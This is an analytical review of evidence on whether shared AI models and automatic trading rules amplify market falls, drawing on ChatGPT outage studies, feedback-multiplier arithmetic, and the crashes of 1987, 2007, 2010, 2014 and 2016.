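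*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares trading in 2,340 shares during 21 full ChatGPT outages with trading at the same time of day on the five days before each outage. The outages occurred during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024 and lasted about 100 minutes on average.

During ChatGPT outages, retail trading volume fell by 5.6%, so some retail investors evidently relied on it. Share prices also moved together less. The largest common movement in five-minute returns explained 11.4% of the variation across the market during outages, compared with 17.0% on comparison days. Volatility fell by 9%, the part of it common to the whole market fell by 27.5%, and the price impact of trades fell by 15%. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes its users' beliefs more alike and turns errors that would have cancelled out into market-wide movements.

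These are the best field data so far on the claim that a shared model affects a market, but the evidence for similar trading is weaker than the evidence for less volatile prices. If ChatGPT made retail investors trade alike, their orders should have been less one-sided during ChatGPT outages, but the average imbalance between their purchases and sales did not change detectably. The imbalance did fluctuate more during outages, and Xiaoxue He interprets its steadiness on normal days as a sign of more similar decisions. The variance formula suggests the opposite, since correlated decisions should make the total fluctuate more.

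In an earlier outage study, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), Cheng and colleagues also found that trading volume, price impact and the variance of returns fell when ChatGPT was down. They drew a conclusion more favourable to ChatGPT, attributing the declines to a loss of informed trading, since informed traders move prices. Volume fell more for companies that had just published news, which fits this explanation.

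Later price movements can help decide between the two accounts, because informed trading should move a price permanently, while an overreaction should reverse. Xiaoxue He found that heavy retail selling on normal days preceded lower prices for some minutes and then a partial recovery over the following days, and that outages weakened this pattern. Most of these differences are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a threshold that chance alone would meet one time in ten, although a narrower measure of selling gives a firmer result. Heavy buying was not followed by a similar reversal. Both accounts could therefore be partly right, as ChatGPT may help people find shares to buy and also encourage them to sell too readily on bad news.

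Researchers can use an outage to measure what happens when people suddenly lose one tool for an hour or two, but the outage does not show who had been using the tool, what they asked or what it answered. Some users will have switched to a competitor, which would make the estimates too low. Others will have formed their views in the morning and traded on them later. Volatility may also fall because people trade less, rather than because their trades are less similar. In 2023 and 2024 a person usually decided whether to act on a chatbot's answer, so the results are an uncertain guide to agents that trade by themselves.

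An outage also does not affect software that does not need the model when it trades. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, examined automated traders on public blockchains. Some exploit price differences between trading venues, and others run "sandwich attacks", buying just before another person's large purchase and selling right after it. Both kinds kept trading at close to their normal rates while AI providers were down. AI may have written some of these programs, and they may share flaws as a result, but an outage would not reveal this.

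Other field evidence is similarly mixed. Xiaoxue He cites a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, in which investors who lost access had more volatile portfolios, with shares that moved together more. That suggests the chatbot had helped individuals to diversify, but it doesn't show whether different investors were diversifying into the same shares.

### Whether AI makes prices more accurate

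If AI brings prices closer to fundamental value, there is less mispricing for a sudden sell-off to correct. Cheng and colleagues found that trading assisted by generative AI made share prices more informative in the long run. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had GPT-4 score headlines that appeared after its training data ended. The scores predicted both the market's first reaction and the slower movement that followed, especially for small companies and bad news. The slower movement means that the market had underreacted at first. Traders who act on the scores should push the price to its new level sooner, especially if many of them agree.

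Evidence from laboratory markets is similar. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language-model agents into a type of experiment known for producing bubbles among human participants. Hansen and Lee report that the agents tended to keep prices near fundamental value. But these agents, like those in the simulation by Ross and colleagues, had the information they needed to calculate that value.

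Shimao's model suggests that a more accurate price may contain less new private information. In the model, investors with better AI rely more on public data and trade less on what they have found out for themselves. An investor who visits a supplier and learns that orders are unexpectedly strong brings the market a new fact, while one who uses AI to find a subtle pattern in published accounts does not, though both may trade profitably. The precision with which the price reveals new private information falls by about 16% after advanced AI arrives and investors retrain their systems. In a related calculation, an observer who can do only simple analysis learns 36% more from the price, because it now contains the conclusions of more powerful systems.

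So prices can become more useful to most people while the market discovers less. In one of Shimao's examples, much of the further loss from retraining came from investors who kept their old models and retrained them on prices that other people's AI had changed. This is one way systems at unconnected firms could grow more alike. It remains theoretical, since Shimao's model measures information in prices and does not track correlation between firms' orders.

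The findings on accuracy are most relevant to the amplification argument on ordinary days. Faster reactions to true news and fewer lasting mispricings are real benefits, and they may well make large corrections rarer. They offer little protection on a day when the information traders share is wrong, because traders can have excellent average accuracy over hundreds of days even if they all make their few errors at the same time.

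### Live agents remain unmeasured

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to a live measurement, using data from one person's trading system. It covers daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American-listed shares, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three models recommended a trade in the same share on the same day, the recommendation was almost always to buy. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, making them equivalent to 1.03 independent decision-makers. A majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model. With three independent models, it would have been right 64.9% of the time.

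The correlation looks extreme partly because of how Zhang measures it. Three models that all recommend buying are bound to be right or wrong together. Zhang also excludes recommendations to hold, so the comparison omits every day on which one model recommended a trade and another did not. The models made more than 2,500 individual recommendations, but there were only 189 cases with recommendations from all three. Over the full set the models differed considerably, with sell recommendations making up 27.5% of DeepSeek's total and 1.8% of Claude's.

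The shared bias also favoured buying, whereas the usual account has AI agents selling together. Even when the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, had fallen over the previous month, 95.6% of the three-way recommendations were unanimous advice to buy. Agents that followed this advice would have supported prices at first. They would also have filled many portfolios with the same shares, which becomes dangerous if a risk limit or margin call later forces the owners to sell.

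Zhang's data come from three models answering one user. No study has yet measured the correlation between live agents that different firms run with their own instructions, data and limits. An exchange can see the orders but usually not which model produced them, and each firm knows its own models but not its competitors' orders. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct even one agent's decision. A useful measurement would have to match orders from many firms with the model version, instructions and inputs behind each one, and include days when markets were under stress.

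## How automatic selling feeds on falling prices

Funds that own the same shares can sell at the same time even if they disagree about what the shares are worth. Many limit their losses or the risk they carry. When prices fall, these funds sell to stay within their limits. The sales push prices down further, which sets off more sales.

### From a 5% fall to 8.3%

Suppose bad news lowers a share index by 5%, and every 1% fall triggers automatic sales that lower the index by a further 0.4%. The first 5% leads to another 2%, the 2% leads to 0.8%, and the 0.8% leads to 0.32%. Each fall is smaller than the last, and the total is about 8.3%.

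If S is the initial fall and k is the further fall that each 1% produces, the total fall T is the initial fall plus k times the total:

T = S + k·T, which gives T = S / (1 − k)

The fraction 1/(1 − k) is the *feedback multiplier*. Kohli derives the same formula for AI agents that follow automatic selling rules. The multiplier is 1.25 when k is 0.2, 5 when k is 0.8 and 20 when k is 0.95. Once k reaches 1, the steps no longer shrink, and the fall stops only when the systems have nothing left to sell, buyers arrive or the exchange halts trading.

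Feedback adds T − S = k·T to the fall, so k is also the fraction of the total fall due to feedback. In the example, feedback accounts for 3.3 of the 8.3 percentage points, or 40%.

The value of k is the price impact of a sale multiplied by the amount the systems sell and by the share of those sales that reaches the market before buyers do. For example, a hundred funds might each have to sell $80 million after a 1% fall, or $8 billion in all. If half of that reaches the market before buyers arrive, and each $1 billion sold without waiting buyers lowers the index by 0.1%, k is 0.1 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

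| Share of sales that arrives before buyers | k | Total fall after an initial 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.2 | 6.25% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 8.3% |
| 100% | 0.8 | 25% |

The funds own the same assets and have to sell the same amount in every row, yet the total fall ranges from 6.25% to 25%. Which row applies depends on how similar the funds' reactions are and how quickly they sell. If some funds check their losses daily and others monthly, the sales are spread out, and investors looking for bargains have time to find cash and place bids. If all hundred run software that measures the same loss in the same second, the whole $8 billion of sales may reach the market before those bids do.

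Faster buyers lower k for the same reason. The language-model agents that Ross and colleagues tested usually bought when the price was below value. Similar agents could steady a falling market if they had cash and a sound estimate of value.

In practice, k changes during a fall. It shrinks if each extra billion of sales moves the price less than the one before, which is why the cascades in Kohli's simulations are usually self-limiting. It grows if market makers withdraw, because the same sale then moves the price more.

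### Rules that sell without an opinion

Portfolio insurance is a rule for selling shares as they fall, to keep a portfolio's value above a chosen floor. In a simple version, an investor with $100 million sets the floor at $80 million and keeps three times the $20 million cushion above it, or $60 million, in shares. If shares fall by 10%, the holding is worth $54 million and the cushion shrinks to $14 million. The rule now allows only $42 million in shares, so the investor sells $12 million, a fifth of the original holding. Under the same rule the investor buys after a rise, so it can amplify a boom as well as a crash.

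Volatility targeting responds to the size of price moves. Many funds estimate volatility with a running average that gives, for example, 94% of the weight to the previous estimate of variance and 6% to the square of the latest daily move. If a fund is fully invested when its estimate of daily volatility is 1%, a 1% fall leaves the estimate unchanged and triggers no sale. A 3% fall raises the estimate to about 1.22%, and the fund sells about 18% of its shares. It would sell just as much after a 3% rise, dampening the rise. The rule therefore amplifies sharp falls and has little effect on gentle ones. Kohli cites an estimate that up to $2 trillion is under some form of volatility management.

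Banks and funds also limit *value at risk*, the loss that a position should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. Suppose a trading desk holds a $400 million position whose value at risk on calm days equals the desk's limit of $10 million. If measured volatility rises by half, the value at risk rises to $15 million, and the desk must sell a third of the position unless its managers raise the limit. A single desk can usually do this without trouble. Kohli cites work by Danielsson and colleagues (2004) showing that prices become more volatile when such limits apply uniformly, because many desks then have to sell in response to the same rise in volatility.

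None of these rules contains an estimate of what a share is worth, so a manager may think that shares have become cheap and still have to sell them. Two funds could use unrelated AI models to choose their shares and still send the same sell order because they measure risk in the same way. A comparison of forecasts, such as McClellan's test of eight language models, would not detect this kind of correlation.

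### October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by 22.6%. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), in what is usually called the Brady report, traced the start of the crash to the week before. An unexpectedly large trade deficit pushed up interest rates, and a tax bill lowered the share prices of companies that investors saw as takeover targets. By Friday evening the market was down about 10%.

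Portfolio insurers managed between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. Under a typical model, an insurer had to sell over 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall, so the insurers should already have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one client learned that under its model it had to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

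The insurers sold mostly index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. When the futures became cheaper than the shares, other traders bought futures and sold the shares. This spread the selling from Chicago's futures market to the New York Stock Exchange.

1. In the first half-hour of futures trading, a few insurers sold just under $400 million of futures, 28% of the public's volume.
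2. Between 11:40 and 14:00, insurers sold about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of shares. The Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950.
3. At about 14:00 one institution stopped after selling 13 batches of shares worth almost $100 million each. Traders who linked the two markets also held back, because the exchange's order system was running late. By 14:45 the Dow had recovered to 2,000.
4. The insurers kept selling futures, and the Dow closed at 1,738.

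Prices rose as soon as some of the forced selling paused at 14:00, which fits the feedback account well. The last hour fits it less well, because portfolio insurers sold about $660 million of futures in the final 90 minutes of futures trading, half as much as in the late morning and early afternoon, yet the Dow fell further. Each dollar of selling was moving prices much more, partly because buyers had withdrawn.

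Some of the forced selling came from mutual funds that had to repay departing customers, not from formulas. One group of these funds accounted for about a quarter of the New York exchange's trading in the first half-hour. Portfolio insurance was also only partly automatic, because people carried out the instructions that models produced. Its sales on Monday were still a small fraction of what the formulas required. Software that sold the whole backlog at the opening would have left buyers even less time to respond.

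### How much the insurers explain

Economists disagree widely about how much of the 1987 crash portfolio insurers caused. Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out that the insurers' sales on 19 October came to 0.2% of the value of American shares. They doubted that selling one share in 500 could lower the market by 20%. Merton Miller and Richard Roll looked for the cause in new information about the economy, but nobody has found news that seems large enough to explain the fall.

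*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) compares two estimates of how far the insurers' selling lowered prices. Over four days the insurers sold $13.75 billion of futures and shares, about two-thirds of a normal day's trading in both markets. On the conventional assumption that selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 1%, those sales explain a fall of 0.63%. The paper's new calculation gives a fall of 16.8%. Prices actually fell by 32%.

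The difference comes from how they apply evidence from single companies to the whole market. Their formula is based on about 400,000 orders in individual American shares between 2001 and 2005. They argue that trading in the whole market runs about 225 times as fast as in a typical share. Selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is then like selling 5% of a company's daily volume on each of 225 days in a row, which would move its price a lot.

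The conventional estimate implies a k of about 0.02 in the multiplier, and the new one implies a k of about 0.5. Even at the higher figure, news and everyone else's selling must account for about 15 percentage points of the fall. The higher figure also depends on the assumption that price impact grows in proportion to the amount sold. In a 2019 draft of the article, Kyle and Obizhaeva reported that other standard models, including ones in which impact grows more slowly, explain a fall of no more than 2%. Their own formula has a mixed record in other episodes. It predicts a fall of 10.8% for Société Générale's emergency sales in 2008, when prices fell by 9.4%, but a fall of 46% for the last week of October 1929, when prices fell by 25%.

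Leland later helped to explain how small sales could have a large effect. In the model of Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, investors use prices to judge what others know. An investor who sees heavy selling cannot tell whether the seller has bad news or is only following a formula. If investors suspect bad news, a lower price no longer looks like a bargain, so the buyers who would normally stop the fall stay away and each sale lowers the price by more. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, a commentary on the episode, reports that in the model, insured assets worth 5% of the market can set off a 30% fall if nobody recognises that the insurers are selling by formula.

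Insured assets in 1987 were closer to 2% of the market on the task force's figures, and many traders knew that insurers were selling. The example therefore shows that the mechanism can be powerful but does not estimate its effect in 1987. It also suggests a simple remedy, which Miller raised too. If the insurers had announced their sales in advance, buyers might have come forward sooner.

The American futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), rejected this whole account in its report on the crash. It argued that a cascade between futures and shares could at most be a short-lived result of a change in the market's equilibrium price, not its cause. The Dow's slow recovery gives this view some support. The index regained almost 200 points in the first hour of Tuesday's trading but took more than a year to return to its level of the Friday before the crash. If mistaken reactions to mechanical selling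 had been the only cause of the fall, prices should have recovered sooner.

The timing on Monday makes an effect of less than 1% hard to believe, and even by the highest estimate the insurers caused only about half the fall. That range is wide, but it rules out both a negligible effect and the insurers causing the crash alone.

### Similar funds in August 2007

Between 7 and 9 August 2007, several of the most successful quantitative hedge funds suffered record losses, although the American share market rose on the first two of those days. Most of these funds were market-neutral. They bought shares their models rated highly and sold short an equal value of others, borrowing those shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. A general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on their portfolios.

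Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to quantitative funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy similar to the ones the funds used. Each day it bought the stocks that had done worst the day before and sold short those that had done best. Over three days in August 2007 it lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86%, a total of 6.85%. The strategy's average daily return had shrunk from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007, and funds had borrowed more to make up for it. A fund following the strategy with long and short positions totalling eight times its capital would have lost over a quarter of its money in those three days.

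Their explanation is that one or more large funds had to close their positions quickly, perhaps to meet margin calls on losing mortgage investments. To do so, a fund sells the shares it owns, which lowers their prices, and buys back the ones it had sold short, which raises theirs. Funds with similar portfolios then lose money on both the shares they own and those they have sold short. Some reach their own loss or borrowing limits and close positions too, which moves prices further in the same directions.

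The portfolios were alike because the funds had studied the same historical data and found the same patterns. Many also used the same commercial software to measure risk. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy was almost unaffected in August 1998, when Russia's default caused heavy losses at hedge funds that traded bonds. By 2007, however, funds had put far more money into such strategies and were borrowing more, and more firms held both credit investments and share portfolios. A shock in credit markets could therefore force sales of shares that had nothing to do with mortgages.

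In a sequel, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to date the selling more precisely. They found a short wave on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30, and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until about 13:00. Their measure of price impact had risen by half by 26 July, so k was probably growing well before the worst losses. From 8 August, some of the fast-trading funds that usually absorbed such sales seem to have withdrawn.

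The rebound is the strongest evidence that the sales reflected little news about the companies. The simulated strategy gained 5.92% on Friday 10 August, but this overstates the recovery because the strategy takes larger positions after a day of large price moves. The sequel includes a better test, using five portfolios based on standard measures such as a company's accounting value relative to its share price. By the close on Monday 13 August, all five were within 2% of their value on the morning of 8 August. Funds that had cut their positions on Wednesday or Thursday locked in losses that would otherwise have been temporary.

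Forced selling can therefore explain most of the price moves that hurt these funds, but the contribution of feedback is unknown. Kyle and Obizhaeva left the episode out of their study because nobody has published the size of the sales. Without that figure, nobody can separate the first liquidation from the ones it triggered. Khandani and Lo also consider the possibility that there was no single distressed seller, and that several managers independently decided to reduce their borrowing without realising how many others held the same shares. They stress that all their evidence is indirect. It is also unclear how much of the selling was automatic, since managers and lenders made many of the decisions to cut risk, so the episode is better evidence about similar portfolios and similar limits than about software acting alone.

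### Buying volatility at the close

In the first two episodes, losses forced investors to sell, but on 5 February 2018 an automatic rule forced funds to buy protection against further turmoil. American share prices fell sharply that day, and the VIX, an index of the share-market volatility implied by option prices, more than doubled. Several exchange-traded products had to deliver a fixed multiple of the daily return on VIX futures, which required adjusting their holdings at the end of every day.

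Suppose a fund with $1 billion promises the opposite of the futures' daily return. It starts the day short $1 billion of futures. If the futures rise by 20%, the fund loses $200 million and has $800 million left, but its short position has grown to $1.2 billion. To bring that position back in line with its assets for the next day, it must buy back $400 million of futures.

Another fund with $1 billion promises twice the daily return, so it owns $2 billion of futures. After the same 20% rise, its futures are worth $2.4 billion and its assets $1.4 billion. It now needs $2.8 billion of futures, so it must also buy $400 million. The investors in these two funds made opposite bets on volatility, yet both funds place the same order at about the same time. Their purchases push VIX futures up further, and each fund must buy another $20 million for every extra 1% rise.

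The direction of these trades follows from arithmetic, so the loop certainly exists. It best explains the surge in VIX futures around the close and the collapse of products that had bet on calm markets, one of which its issuer then shut down. It explains the fall in shares less well, because much of that fall came earlier in the day. The fall is often attributed instead to investors' growing fear of inflation and higher interest rates. Late purchases of VIX futures could still have pushed share prices down, because dealers who sell these futures may also sell share-index futures to hedge, but that effect depends on how many dealers did so before the market closed.

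Volatility-targeting funds may have added to the selling, mostly over the following days as their estimates of volatility rose. The size of that effect is also uncertain. Kohli replayed the market falls of 2018 with AI-run accounts, many with volatility targets, holding 10% of the market. The accounts deepened the falls by an average of 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.5 points.

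## Flash crashes and the withdrawal of liquidity

Part of the damage in the last hour of trading on 19 October 1987 came from buyers withdrawing. In electronic markets, buyers can withdraw within seconds, which may cause a *flash crash*, a very fast, deep price fall that largely reverses within minutes or hours.

### Why market makers leave together

Market makers limit the risk their software can take, much as banks do with value at risk. Suppose a firm lets its software hold only as many shares as would lose $1,000 in a typical one-minute price move. When that move is 5 cents, the software can hold 20,000 shares. If it grows to 25 cents, the limit drops to 4,000. Software that bought 6,000 shares as the price fell must then stop bidding and sell 2,000, which turns the firm from a buyer into a seller.

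Volatility is one of several triggers for the withdrawal of liquidity. According to BIS's *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), an inquiry by a committee of central banks into a sudden fall in the pound, automated market makers first widen the gap between their buying and selling prices. They stop quoting altogether when losses reach a limit or when prices from other markets look stale or out of line. Human dealers react similarly, but more slowly.

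These limits can make firms leave together because the firms measure the same price swings, take prices from the same exchanges and watch one another's quotes, so one firm's departure makes the next more cautious. Suppose ten market makers supply most of the bids for a share, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in any minute. If they decide independently, all ten leave in the same minute about once in 10 billion minutes. If a single volatility estimate triggers all ten, they leave together about once every ten minutes.

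The table shows what their departure does to an order book.

| Bid price | Shares bid on a calm day | Shares bid after all ten market makers leave |
|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 2,000 | 100 |
| $49.98 | 2,000 | 100 |
| $49.95 | 2,000 | 300 |
| $49.50 | 500 | 500 |
| $48.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $45.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On a calm day, an order to sell 3,000 shares uses up the bids at $50.00 and the last 1,000 shares sell at $49.98, so the price falls by 2 cents. After the market makers leave, the same order uses up all the remaining bids and the last shares sell at $45.00, a fall of 10%.

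How far the price falls depends heavily on how many market makers leave. If they all quote the same amounts and one leaves, the price still falls by only 2 cents. If five leave, it falls by 5 cents. The $5 fall happens only if nearly all of them leave, which is why correlation between market makers matters much more than the caution of any one firm. A joint departure also raises the feedback multiplier.

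Leaving the market can be the right decision for an individual firm. The BIS reports that many institutions were content to have stopped quoting prices during the fall in the pound, even though they missed a chance to buy it very cheaply. In many electronic markets, no rule requires firms to keep quoting.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The best-documented flash crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000 at the time. The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American share-market regulator, published the official account in September 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), quote its main findings and analyse every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. All times are New York time.

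1. Volatility was already high and waiting orders were thinning out when, at 2:32 pm, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect shares that it owned. Its software aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however little time the sale took.
2. Fast trading firms and longer-term investors bought the first contracts. So did arbitrage traders, who sold shares and index funds at the same time and so carried the fall from futures into the share market.
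3. The fast firms then sold about 2,000 contracts that they had just bought, and the price dropped further. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, according to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all volume, but their purchases exceeded their sales by only about 200.
4. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders were left, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. A safeguard at the exchange, CME, automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could enter and cancel orders, but none could execute.
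5. The exchange reopened with an auction and buyers came back. The price rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes and was close to its earlier level by 3:08 pm.

The fund's software sold more when trading volume rose. Rising volume is normally a reasonable sign that the market can absorb more sales, but it can also rise without any new buyer arriving if fast firms pass the same contracts back and forth. A rule to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded, and 7,200 if that volume rose to 80,000. E-mini volume per minute during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the fund group had taken more than five hours over an earlier sale of similar size, using a mixture of manual and automatic orders.

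The intermediaries could not have absorbed the sale. Kirilenko and colleagues identified the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, and called them High Frequency Traders. These accounts did about 34% of all E-mini trading on the three days before the crash, yet their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on those days or on the day of the crash. Nearly 200 smaller market makers that traded in the same way together never held more than 1,500. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors building lasting positions sold, as a group, about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. Arbitrage and other opportunistic traders bought most of the difference.

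A second withdrawal of liquidity followed, this time in individual shares. Large firms told the regulators' staffs that price limits had automatically paused many of their systems, and people then had to decide whether to restart them. Some firms resumed quoting with wider spreads or smaller sizes, and a significant number left the market completely. Sell orders then met almost no bids. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Some shares traded at a cent because the only bids left were placeholders that nobody had expected to be filled.

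Software carried out the large sale, the rapid trading, the pauses at individual firms and the halt that preceded the recovery. People chose to make the sale and to set no limit on price, and they decided how long many market makers stayed away.

### A dispute over the cause

Four days after the crash, CME Group (2010) told legislators that its markets had functioned properly and that it had found no futures trading that contributed to the break in share prices. CME had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the regulators' staffs soon focused on the futures market, and FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that they had picked out one firm that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51 pm.

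The timing and size of the fund's sale suggest that it did not cause the crash alone. The fund had sold about 35,000 contracts when the price hit bottom, and it sold the other 40,000 in the next few minutes, while the price was rising. The whole sale was less than 2% of the day's E-mini volume. Kyle and Obizhaeva use a formula to explain about half of the 1987 crash, and the same formula predicts a fall of only about 0.6% from this sale. The fund's selling was much the same before and after the five-second pause, but many more people were willing to buy after it.

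Researchers disagree about how aggressively the fund sold. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the data company Nanex believed the seller only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen found that its orders were split about evenly between limit orders, which set a minimum price, and market orders, which accept the best price available. They also suggest that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 fund broke down, which would have cut off an important group of buyers. Another team found signs that trading was unusually one-sided hours before the crash.

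In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in west London, with *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, in order to mislead other traders. On the day of the crash, Sarao's software kept large sell orders just above the market price and moved them as the price changed so that they would not trade. The authorities said these orders made up between 20% and 29% of all visible offers to sell E-minis. Traders and algorithms that read the order book would have seen heavy selling pressure that was not real. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016.

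Sarao's plea establishes that he spoofed the market, but not that the spoofing caused the crash. He withdrew the false orders at about 2:40 pm, before the steepest part of the fall, and had used the same method on many other days without a crash. The orders may still have driven away some buyers in the hours before he withdrew them. The trading records that Kirilenko and colleagues used cannot show whether they did, because those records contain only orders that traded.

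The evidence suggests that fast traders amplified the crash. In an earlier version of their study, first dated 2010, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". Their argument rests on how the 16 accounts trade every day. Over the three days before the crash, the accounts made 34% of all aggressive sales (sales that hit a waiting bid), but 55% of those just before the best bid dropped and only 15% of those just after. They use up the last orders at the old price and then offer to trade at the new one. This speeds up small moves in both directions on a calm day, but when the price is falling steadily, it repeatedly removes the last bids before slower traders can respond.

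The statistical test in the 2017 version found no significant change in how the fast traders' holdings moved with prices during the fall, but it did find a change for the smaller market makers. The fast traders therefore did not panic or switch to a special crash strategy. The 2017 version draws no causal conclusion from the test because prices and holdings affect each other.

Kirilenko and colleagues' data do not show how similar the 16 accounts were. To protect confidentiality, they report only the accounts' combined trading, so all 16 might have sold at once or a few might have done most of the selling. The simultaneous pauses in trading individual shares, which the firms themselves described, are better evidence that similar systems mattered. These pauses made the crash worse in the share market, but similarity in the futures market, where the crash began, is only suspected.

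### Treasuries without a large seller

On 15 October 2014 a similar move happened in reverse in the market for American government bonds, the deepest in the world. A bond's yield, the return it offers a buyer, falls when its price rises. The yield on ten-year bonds began to drop at 9:33 am, and Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues, in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15*, put the turning point at 9:39. By 9:45 the yield had fallen by 0.16 percentage points and come back up. It had never before moved that far and back so quickly without an obvious cause.

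The U.S. Treasury and four other public bodies investigated the move using confidential trade records (U.S. Treasury, 2015). Slightly weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, at 8:30, and many investors who had borrowed to bet on higher yields were closing those bets. These facts help to explain why yields fell that morning, but not what happened in the 12 minutes, when no type of trader changed its overall position by much. The investigators found no single cause, and no large order that set off the move.

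They did find that waiting orders had shrunk dramatically in the hour before. The two groups that supplied most of those orders cut back in different ways. Banks quoted much worse prices, and for a time offered almost no bonds for sale. Principal trading firms, which trade their own money and mostly use fast automated systems, kept their prices close to the market but offered smaller amounts. The trading firms' cutbacks removed more orders in total. The best prices on a screen would have looked fairly normal, but anyone with a large order would have found little available at or near those prices.

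The trading firms made most of the purchases that pushed the price up and most of the sales that brought it down, but as a group they kept supplying quotes throughout. The investigators took this as a sign that several different strategies were at work, so the episode is weak evidence that near-identical algorithms acted as one. The market was concentrated, though. The ten most active trading firms did over 90% of such firms' trading in the bonds themselves.

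Just before the 12 minutes began, trading software also cancelled so many orders that the futures exchange's processing slowed, and traders waited longer for their own orders to go through. The investigators could not say whether this delay helped cause the price move or merely accompanied it.

### Thirty-eight seconds in the pound

Sterling's flash crash came at a much quieter time. At 00:07:03 in London on 7 October 2016, the pound was worth $1.2600. Over the next eight seconds, £252 million was traded on one of the main platforms and the price fell to $1.2494. The BIS describes this first stage as orderly. Sellers far outnumbered buyers, but the gap between buying and selling prices hardly changed.

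At 00:07:15 the fall triggered an automatic ten-second pause in sterling futures at CME. Dealers in the currency market, where trading continued, widened their quotes sharply. Within 20 seconds the pound had fallen to $1.20, and sell orders had used up all the waiting bids on several platforms. At 00:07:41 it traded at $1.1491, down almost 9% in 38 seconds. By 00:20 it had recovered to about 2% below its starting point.

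Much of the selling seems to have been mechanical. If a bank has sold a client the right to sell it pounds at $1.24 each, then as the rate falls towards $1.24, the bank becomes more likely to have to pay more for pounds than they are worth. It protects itself by selling pounds now, and may do this automatically, without checking how many buyers there are. Other investors had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price reaches a set level. Using supervisory data on 12 banks, BIS estimated the potential sales from these two sources at about £3.5 billion over the whole fall. Total trading on the two main platforms during those ten minutes was just over £2 billion. Not all of the potential sales can have happened, but they were easily large enough to matter, and they tailed off at about the price where the fall stopped.

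*New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, concluded that banks and other dealers had amplified the fall by leaving the market. BIS found that those who left included large banks, fast trading firms and firms serving retail customers. They stayed away for between two and 30 minutes. Some systems restarted automatically once conditions calmed, but many needed a manager's approval. Overnight staff also tended to have less experience of trading sterling and lower risk limits, and some feared they would later get into trouble for trading at such odd prices.

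A shared input may have linked dealers' decisions to withdraw in the sterling crash. Some market makers rely on CME's futures prices to set their quotes, so the pause in futures trading deprived them all of the same information at once. This is the closest any of the three inquiries comes to identifying a common component in different firms' systems. But BIS could not separate the effect of the pause from that of the steep fall two seconds earlier, which would have frightened dealers anyway. The joint withdrawal is well established, but the common data feed is a plausible but unproven reason for it.

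The trigger remains unknown. Early reports blamed a newspaper story about the French president's demand for tough Brexit negotiations, but the story appeared at 00:07:13, after the first stage of the fall had ended.

### Features that recur

| | E-mini, 2010 | Treasuries, 2014 | Sterling, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large single order known | Yes | No | No |
| Time of day | Normal trading hours | Normal trading hours | After midnight in London |
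| Waiting orders | Thinning before the fall | Shrank over an hour | Thin at that hour, then vanished |
| Likely forced or mechanical trades | The fund's 9% rule | Closing of losing bets, mostly before the 12 minutes | Option hedging and stop-loss orders |
| Futures pause | Five seconds, then recovery | None | Several, while the currency market stayed open |

All three episodes had unusually heavy trading, few waiting orders, no news large enough to justify the move and a quick reversal. High volume is therefore not a reliable sign of a healthy market. The reversals suggest that most of each move had nothing to do with fundamental value, although sterling ended the day 1.7% lower.

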